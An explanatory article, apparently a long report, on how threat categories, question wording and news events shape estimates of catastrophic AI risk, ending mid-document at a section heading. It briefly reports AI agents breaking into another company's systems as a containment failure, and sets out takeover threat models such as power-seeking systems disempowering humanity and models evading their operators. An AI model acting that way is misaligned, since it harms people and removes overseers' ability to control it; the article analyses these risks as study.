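# How threat categories and headline events shape public, expert and policy estimates of catastrophic AI risk

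## What an estimate of catastrophic AI risk refers to

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are probabilities that people assign to very large harms from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Estimates from AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and members of the public range from well under 1% to 99.99%, the figure that *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They vary partly because people disagree about how capable AI will become and whether its developers can control it, and partly because people are answering different questions. The best-known kind of estimate is p(doom), short for "probability of doom", an informal number for the chance of an AI disaster. People often give a p(doom) without specifying an outcome, a cause or a date.

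P(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their builders intend. He publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* soon compared his estimate with older ones from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks (10–20%), Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (25%).

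The numbers on a list like that look like a fairly narrow range of opinion about one event. Amodei's 25% comes from a conference a year earlier, where an interviewer asked for his p(doom) and he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records no specific outcome, cause or date in his answer, but explains the question as being about AI destroying humanity. Windows Central ran the same 25% under a warning about job losses and then wrote of AI "dooming us all".

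Hinton's figure has also been attached to different outcomes. In December 2025 he put the chance that AI takes over the world at 10–20%, according to Mint's *'Godfather of AI' warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. People might survive a takeover, but by the following September the same range was circulating as his estimate of extinction. When a BBC interviewer asked him that month about AI killing everyone, he did call 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", and he thought it very foolish to assume a figure as low as 1%. He also said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that remark in full, but most lists of p(doom) figures omit it.

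Some accounts also misreported an estimate's date or source. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticises the industry's use of such numbers, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restated it a few lines later as "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* misattributed the 10% to Coxon.

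### The five parts of an estimate

A usable estimate fixes five things:

- **Threat category:** the class of causes that counts. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI as a tool. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop or correct.
- **Severity threshold:** the least harm that counts, such as 50 deaths, a million deaths or a tenth of humanity.
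- **Time horizon:** the date by which the harm must happen.
- **Condition:** whatever the estimate takes for granted, such as rapid AI progress or no new safeguards.
- **Believer:** the person or group whose judgement the number expresses.

Hubinger's statement does better on this test than anything else in the September lists. It has an outcome, a date and a believer, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* rightly stresses that the figure was his own, not an official Anthropic estimate. He added a cause in a follow-up post where, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he rated the risk from current models as low and said he was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from AI that improves itself. The statement still lacks a condition, so a reader cannot tell whether his 10% assumes that development continues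 at its present pace or already allows for the chance that governments slow it down.

Take the vague claim "there is a 20% chance that AI ends in catastrophe". At least three precise claims could stand behind it:

| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat category | Misuse: someone uses AI to make and release a pathogen | Loss of control | Any AI cause |
| Severity threshold | At least one million deaths | More than a tenth of humanity dies | No humans survive |
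| Time horizon | End of 2030 | End of 2050 | September 2036 |
| Condition | No new safeguards | AI matches the best humans at nearly all tasks by 2030 | None |
| Believer | Median of a panel of biosecurity specialists | Median of a panel of forecasters | One named researcher |

Someone who expects AI to remain a tool might accept 5% for A and far less than 1% for B and C. Someone who expects uncontrollable superintelligence within a few years might put B far above A. Neither is being inconsistent, because these probabilities must follow a set order only when one part of the estimate changes and the others stay the same. If the cause, date, condition and person making the estimate are the same, extinction cannot be more probable than the death of a tenth of humanity, which cannot be more probable than a million deaths. Likewise, a later deadline cannot lower the probability if the other parts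 stay the same.

The effect of the condition is easy to underrate. In a mid-2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. An unconditional figure mixes the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow)

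Suppose, for simplicity, that AI progress will be either rapid, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or slow, with a 1% risk. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. Someone who gives it an 80% chance would estimate 4.2%. Their overall estimates differ by more than a factor of two, even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

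None of this is specific to AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert forecasts accountable by requiring an objective measure and a deadline. Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused deaths at several thresholds, from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. The lower thresholds are useful because people can observe whether smaller disasters happen and may learn from them about larger ones.

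### Classifying the threats

The threat category causes the most trouble of the five parts because there is no agreed list of categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, uses three groups. Malicious use, which corresponds to misuse as defined above, covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society and include disruption of labour markets and the erosion of people's autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

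*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offers a finer classification. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in two ways. The first is by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after the system's release. The second is by type of hazard or harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains that range from discrimination and privacy to weapons, concentration of power and AI systems pursuing their own goals. The average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, so totals for "AI risk" from two frameworks may have little in common. The team also found that the same term can refer to different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government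 watching its citizens. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a subdomain with more entries is not necessarily more dangerous.

Severity needs its own scale because harms with the same cause can differ greatly in size. A scam email and an engineered pandemic, for example, are both misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause and separately by size.

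These categories overlap, no matter how carefully anyone draws them. One of the repository's subdomains covers cyberattacks and weapons, and another covers AI "possessing dangerous capabilities". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate all 24 subdomains and had to explain how these two differ. They put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons, and harm that could result from any of misuse, misaligned goals or accident under dangerous capabilities. They concede that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The overlap arises because a single disaster may involve both what a person does, which the first subdomain describes, and what a system can do, which the second describes. If the developer had rushed the system's release to beat a rival, a third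 subdomain, competitive dynamics, would also fit.

Overlapping threat categories do no harm in a checklist, where the aim is to miss nothing, but they matter when people assign each category a probability, because the same hypothetical pandemic can then count toward two or three of those probabilities.

### Probability, worry, priority and salience

A judged probability is a belief about how likely an outcome is. Even a precise one doesn't establish how much people worry about a threat, how salient it is or what priority it should have. Worry is an emotional response, salience is how readily a threat comes to mind or how much attention it gets, and priority is a decision about where to put effort. Survey questions and news reports often use one of these four in place of another.

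In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change, and that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be about AI. His case for the institute does not require a high estimate of the risk. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That figure is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points and a population of just over eight billion. If he meant 0.1% of an existing 10% risk, it would be a tenth as large. Either way, the argument for priority rests on how much action can reduce the risk, so a person could accept it without feeling worried.

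People can also agree on a probability but disagree about priority, and someone can give AI risk low priority without thinking the risk is zero. For example, *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes speakers who argue that a danger centuries away is better left to people living closer to that time, and others who rank different catastrophic threats higher.

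Experts' main worries can also differ from the risks they rate as most severe. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's top concerns but only 20th by rated severity. Salience may explain the difference, but the two rankings come from somewhat different groups of experts, because the experts chose their concerns from the whole list and rated severity only within their own fields. The September debate is a clearer case, because salience rose within days, far faster than the estimates had changed. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, although influential researchers had been stating similar odds for years.

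"Calibration" has two meanings in arguments about whether the public worries too much or too little. In one, forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which can never exist for extinction. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their panel's figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

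AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that policy should not rest on these probabilities because forecasters cannot justify them to a sceptic. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to serve as a guide, and no model of AI development compares with the physics that lets astronomers estimate asteroid risk, so forecasters have only subjective judgement. That is a good reason to object when an official cites 10% as though someone had measured it, but a weaker reason to disregard the danger, because a very low estimate has no better method behind it and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. The essay also argues that a liberal state owes people a justification before it restricts them, but this concerns legitimacy, not the size of the risk.

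Policy is well calibrated, in the other sense, when each threat gets attention in proportion to its risk and to what action can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the first criterion when it refers to institutions acting in proportion to severity and likelihood. The second criterion keeps a government from spending heavily on a grave threat that the money cannot reduce. Policy can be reasonably calibrated with rough probabilities, provided that errors in them would not change the order of priorities.

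### Three forms of conflation

Conflation means treating distinct risks as the same, so that a claim about one is taken as a claim about another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds conflation both in writers who stress extinction and in their critics. An article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence without noting the shifts. The paper proposes reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. Grey and Segerie also count a permanent totalitarian regime as existential, so even careful writers need to state which sense they mean.

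Adding unlike threats into a single figure is one form of conflation. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the other six more than 5%. These add up to more than 210%, which cannot be a probability. The researchers warn against inferring even a high chance of at least one catastrophe, since they did not ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated. Even a correctly calculated total can mislead, because it can hide differences between the threats it combines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides p(doom) into four scenarios and points out that different mixtures with the same total lead to different economic growth and welfare. Different mixtures would also call for different remedies, since stricter checks on who may use a model do little about a model that evades its own operators.

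People also use evidence about one threat to judge another, and when they do, they need to name the mechanism that the two threats share. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many incidents and strong evidence for AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud, and stresses that evidence and severity differ from risk to risk. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A rise in AI-assisted fraud is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system will escape control, and the lack of any AI-made pandemic so far is no reason to worry less about cyberattacks. Some evidence does apply to more than one threat. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the episode was relevant to both cyberattack and loss of control, because it involved hacking skill and a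 failure of containment. It was much less relevant to pathogens.

The remaining form of this mistake is treating an estimate for one level of severity as an estimate for another, as happened when Amodei's "really, really badly" turned into the destruction of humanity. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, grouped different outcomes together in September when he wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that International Business Times quotes. The same mistake is easy to make with formal studies, because "catastrophic" has no standard threshold. Saeri and colleagues count either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, while some forecasting tournaments set the threshold near 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count as a catastrophe in one study and fall far short of the threshold in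 another.

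## How splitting or merging threats changes a probability

An estimate of "AI risk" usually combines several threats. Probability theory limits how high or low the total can be, given the probability of each threat. People's judgements often break those limits, in ways that depend on whether they are looking at a list of threats, a single label for them or a story.

### The limits on a total

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an AI-assisted pandemic has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe by some date, an AI-run cyberattack a 4% chance and a loss of control a 3% chance, all with the same severity threshold and condition. The chance that at least one of them happens cannot be below 6%, because every future that contains the pandemic contains at least one catastrophe. Nor can it be above 13%, the sum, because adding the three figures already counts every catastrophic future at least once. In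 general:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 1, if the sum is larger)

The answer is 13% if no two of the threats can strike in the same future, and 6% if the cyberattack and the loss of control only ever happen in futures that also contain the pandemic. If the threats are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the forecaster can multiply the chances of escaping each:

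1 − (0.94 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 12.5%

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI, because the arrival of very capable systems before reliable safeguards would make all three threats more likely. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening, that the threats would then have probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30%, and that none of them could occur otherwise. Each threat's overall probability is unchanged (6%, 4% and 3%), but the chance of at least one falls to about 8.3% because the threats are now more likely to occur together.

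When threats can coincide, the sum of their probabilities still gives the expected number of disasters, though not the chance of having at least one. For extinction, the sum can exactly equal the probability of extinction. Humanity can die out only once, so if a forecaster attributes each possible extinction to a single main cause, no two causes overlap and their probabilities add.

With many threats, the upper and lower limits on the combined probability are too far apart to be useful. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered 24 risks, most with estimates of at least 10%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 89%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as about 10%. A reader can't determine from the separate estimates which figure is closer.

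Overlapping categories inflate the sum further. Suppose an assessor gives "weapons" 4%, "dangerous capabilities" 3% and "competitive dynamics" 3%, and all three figures include the same 2% chance that someone starts a pandemic with a hastily released model. If nothing else overlaps, the sum is 10% but the chance of at least one disaster is 6%, made up of 2% for the shared pandemic and 2%, 1% and 1% for what remains in each category. The assessor can avoid this by assigning each scenario to a single category before estimating probabilities, or by directly estimating the chance of at least one disaster.

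Splitting a threat correctly does not change its total probability. If misuse has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probabilities of its non-overlapping parts must still combine to 6%. Psychologists have been showing for half a century that people's estimates do not follow this rule.

### What people forget when a list is short

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that group the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. They asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the branches of a tree. Some people saw the full tree, which had six named causes and a seventh branch, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. The researchers warned every group that the named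 causes probably did not cover everything.

Anyone who kept the missing causes in mind would have moved their share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average shares:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
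| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if it had absorbed the missing causes | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People shifted most of the probability of the removed branches to the branches that remained. Expertise helped surprisingly little. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience who saw the pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely, so leaving out branches can lower the overall estimate as well as distort how it is divided among causes.

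*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two branches, although adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects. A questionnaire that lists cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control, followed by "any other AI cause", has the same structure as the car problem. If misuse is split into four lines and loss of control is left as one, respondents may give misuse a larger share of the total probability just because of the layout.

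### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than its outcome

A conjunction is an event with several parts that must all occur, and it can never be more probable than any of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people routinely judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous problem describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

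The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first option as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of a new group rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Among 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale. The lower figures suggest that wording and training matter a good deal, but neither eliminated the error. A group of physicians made the same error despite their professional knowledge, ranking an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

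Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a description fits their picture of a person or a process, then report that fit as a probability. Linda's biography fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller. When the researchers removed the biography and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost no one rated a feminist bank teller as more likely than a bank teller.

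A plausible cause can make an event seem more likely, just as a good match can, and this matters more for disasters. In April 1982, the researchers asked one group of students to estimate the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood with that many deaths. The earthquake version drew a higher average estimate, 3.1% against 2.2%, even though it is only one way for such a flood to happen. The team put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Their average estimate was 0.14% for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but 0.47% for both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break.

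Each forecaster in that experiment saw only one version, so the inconsistency appears only when the groups are compared. The same is true of a large survey of AI researchers, in which a narrower question about extinction drew a higher median estimate than a broader one.

Readers of a detailed account of an AI takeover may mistakenly judge that particular story to be more probable than takeover in general. Each added step, such as a stolen model or a bribed official, makes the account easier to picture but can only make it less probable. Readers can still learn from such accounts. Someone who had never considered that an AI system could pay people to act for it has learned of a possible route to takeover, and may sensibly raise their estimate for takeover in general.

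### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a single account of these results. Ordinary probability theory attaches probabilities to events. Support theory holds that people attach them to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for someone judging whether A rather than B is true:

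P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence the person finds for it as described. It can come from data, from memory or from an impression of similarity. The theory's other assumption concerns a description H and two non-overlapping parts, H₁ and H₂, that together cover it:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

People give a general label no more support than a description that lists its parts, and they give that description no more support than the parts receive in total when judged separately.

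In an invented example, "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has 18, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 2/20, or 10%. Listing the routes to catastrophe might raise its support to 3, making the probability 3/21, or 14%. Listing ways things could go well instead, such as effective safeguards, slower progress or international limits, might raise the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 27, making the probability of catastrophe 2/29, or 7%. The same person with the same knowledge could therefore answer 7% or 14%, depending on which side the questioner describes in detail.

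Psychologists call replacing a label with a list of possibilities "unpacking". It can work through memory, by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, or through attention, by giving more weight to possibilities they already had in mind. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tried to separate these two effects in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*.

In a test of memory, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also saw appendicitis and two further diagnoses, which all fall under "none of the above" on the short list. The doctors with the short list gave that category an average of 50%, while those with the longer list gave its parts a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer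 one, although both groups read about the same patient.

For attention, the team gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
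| Total | 164% |

The patient must have exactly one of these outcomes, so the probabilities should total 100%. The team attributed this result to attention, because an experienced doctor is unlikely to have forgotten that patients can live for between one and ten years.

To test whether people simply overrate whatever a question asks about, the researchers asked some medical students for the chance that the same patient would survive the hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities and the question made both visible. This suggests that asking "will there be a catastrophe or not?" in an AI survey distorts estimates less than asking a series of questions about particular catastrophes.

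In the 1997 experiment, 115 students and staff at Stanford judged the chance that a social science student was majoring in each of four subjects. Only seven gave figures that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the student had taken a course that fitted all four majors, such as statistics, than when the course fitted none of them well, such as French literature. Evidence that made every major seem more likely raised all four estimates, even though only one could be correct.

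News of a more capable AI model could act like the statistics course, making misuse, accidents and loss of control all seem more likely at once. For AI, however, a rise in every estimate need not be a mistake. The probabilities of the four majors had to total 100%, but a list of AI catastrophes leaves out the possibility that none happens, and a dangerous new capability may really make that possibility less likely. The experiment is a reason to check whether the estimates rose too far, but the rise alone doesn't show whether they did.

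Naming more possibilities separately can directly affect decisions. When Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students, 20% recommended a brain scan if the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did if it also named four more serious conditions. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

### When a list lowers the estimate

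Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Two 1997 results by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky are standard evidence that unpacking raises estimates. Their participants gave "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a higher probability than "homicide", and "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" a higher probability than the absence of a guilty verdict. But *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) points out that Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted the effect three times and found it only twice.

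Their own experiment had 162 students in Britain and the United States. One item described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pet. Some students saw only that general question. Others saw a version that first named a typical example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or an atypical one, "horses or some other types of pets". Across the items, students' estimates averaged 56.2% for the general version. Naming a typical example barely changed the average (57.3%), but naming an atypical one lowered it to 44.6%.

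Logically, "horses or some other types of pets" covers everything that "some types of pets" covers. The researchers argue that people read a category narrowly, as its most typical members. Naming a typical example adds nothing because people would have thought of it anyway, but an unusual one leads them to judge a case with little evidence behind it in place of cases with better evidence. The unusual example had this effect only when it was part of what people were judging. Students who had memorised a word list containing "horses" before the general question gave an average of 55.0%.

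*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, by Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, found the same pattern. Listing typical examples had no effect on probability estimates, and listing atypical ones lowered them. Participants judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Rottenstreich's earlier work with Tversky had helped build support theory, but the paper concludes that the theory as it stood could not account for the results.

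The variety of the examples in a question also affects estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked people how likely certain events were, such as an Italian businessman travelling to a European city within a month. Some people were given Warsaw, Budapest and Prague as examples, while others were given Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, and both lists ended with "some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, estimates were higher overall when the examples were more varied. In the pilot, the average estimate for a question without examples fell between the averages for the more and less varied lists.

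None of these experiments concerned AI, but they suggest that listing examples doesn't always shift estimates in the same direction. A question about "AI disasters, including cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control" would probably raise estimates by reminding people of different ways a disaster could happen. One that mentions three kinds of cyberattack could lead people to think only of hacking. A question that opens with an AI system converting the planet into paperclips, an old thought experiment about badly chosen goals, might lower estimates for AI catastrophe in general among people who find that example absurd.

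### Multiplying a chain of steps

Lists divide a risk into alternative routes. An analyst can also divide one route into the steps it requires, estimate each step and multiply. The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that can make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. The danger is that such systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. The original argument has six premises, with a deadline of 2070:

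| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
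| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, about a year after first sharing the report, he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Small changes to the premises can double a six-step product, so a doubling need not reflect a major change of mind. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for any of these premises. Carlsmith's own sensitivity tests gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled would get 9.9% without becoming more pessimistic about whether people can control the systems.

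The usual objection to such estimates is that they commit the "multiple-stage fallacy", named by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A writer can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing enough steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. A favourite example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 argument that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, the product was about 2%. Trump's win does not by itself refute that forecast, but a candidate who had survived the earlier stages clearly had a better than 50% chance at the later ones.

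Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and disaster needs four failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The overall chance of each failure is therefore 50%, and multiplying the four together gives 6%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases, (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or 33%. The simple product is too low because it ignores that the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, which should raise the estimates for the other three.

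Yudkowsky also thinks that people are reluctant to give probabilities such as 97% even when a step is nearly certain, and these underestimates compound when the probabilities are multiplied. A chain of steps makes it easy to forget that the outcome could happen without one of them.

The first complaint does not apply to Carlsmith's method as written, because he estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying such conditional probabilities is exact. It is less clear whether people can imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and then judge how likely the fifth is. It is also unclear whether imagining that world should raise or lower their estimate. Enormous damage from power-seeking systems would be evidence that developers' controls do not work, but it might also frighten governments into shutting the systems down.

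Telling the argument in fewer steps partly addresses the worry about length. Carlsmith offers a version with three premises instead of six: the systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe. This version also gives a probability of about 5%. He rightly doubts that it does much to remove framing effects, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A fairer test would give the short and long versions to different people who had seen neither. The choice of steps is also partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims and adds a precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

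Another reply is that refusing to break the risk into steps doesn't remove the bias, because the forecasters of 1982 committed the conjunction fallacy when judging a whole scenario. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Writing down a number for each step at least lets others criticise the weak ones.

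The deeper disagreement is over whether catastrophe or survival requires a chain of events. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that survival requires many things to go right. If humanity needs six successes and has an 80% chance of each, multiplying gives a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of disaster. The method is the same as Carlsmith's, and the answer depends on whether all those successes are necessary or a few would be enough, which is a question about AI and institutions that correcting for bias cannot settle.

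### Which way each format errs

Adding up the separate probabilities in a long list of threats is likely to give a total that is too high. Threats overlap, and people also tend to give each named item too much probability, which is why the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates added up to 164%. Threats missing from the list are likely to be underestimated, because people rarely assign enough probability to "other causes".

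People asked about a single label such as "AI catastrophe" will more often give a lower probability than they would after considering the different ways one could happen. Someone who pictures only a robot uprising may leave out pandemics and cyberattacks. The higher, unpacked estimate is not necessarily more accurate. All four groups of physicians in Tel Aviv gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature, so a longer description can move people away from the truth. The gap between the two estimates shows how much they depend on wording, but for AI there is no comparable record of frequencies to show which is closer to the truth.

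A long chain of conditions can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on how people use it. People who judge the sequence as a single story tend to rate it too high, while those who put a cautious number on every step and multiply tend to get too low a result, especially if they treat the steps as unrelated. Even an accurate result covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, and those in which misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Someone who accepts his original 5% and puts such other routes at 3% should therefore put the total between 5% and 8%. Quoting the 5% as the whole risk from AI would be a mistake whatever one thinks of his six premises.

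## Experiments on how vivid events and warnings affect judged risk

The examples in a question can change how people answer it, and examples in the news may too. A researcher's resignation or a break-in by AI agents gives people something concrete to think of when they next judge the danger. The evidence that heavy coverage makes people overestimate dramatic risks is weaker than textbooks often suggest, and only a handful of the experiments concern AI.

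### Availability and the causes of death

Availability, which Tversky and Kahneman named in 1973, means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names in which 19 belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Judging by availability usually works because common things are easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples memorable.

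Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked Americans how many people in the United States die each year from each of 41 causes. People tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Even allowing for that tendency, estimates were high for botulism, tornadoes, floods and homicide, and low for diabetes, stroke, asthma and stomach cancer.

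The team also measured coverage in a local newspaper. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. It never mentioned 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that such coverage might explain the errors, but many later writers stated this as fact.

### Pachur's reanalysis

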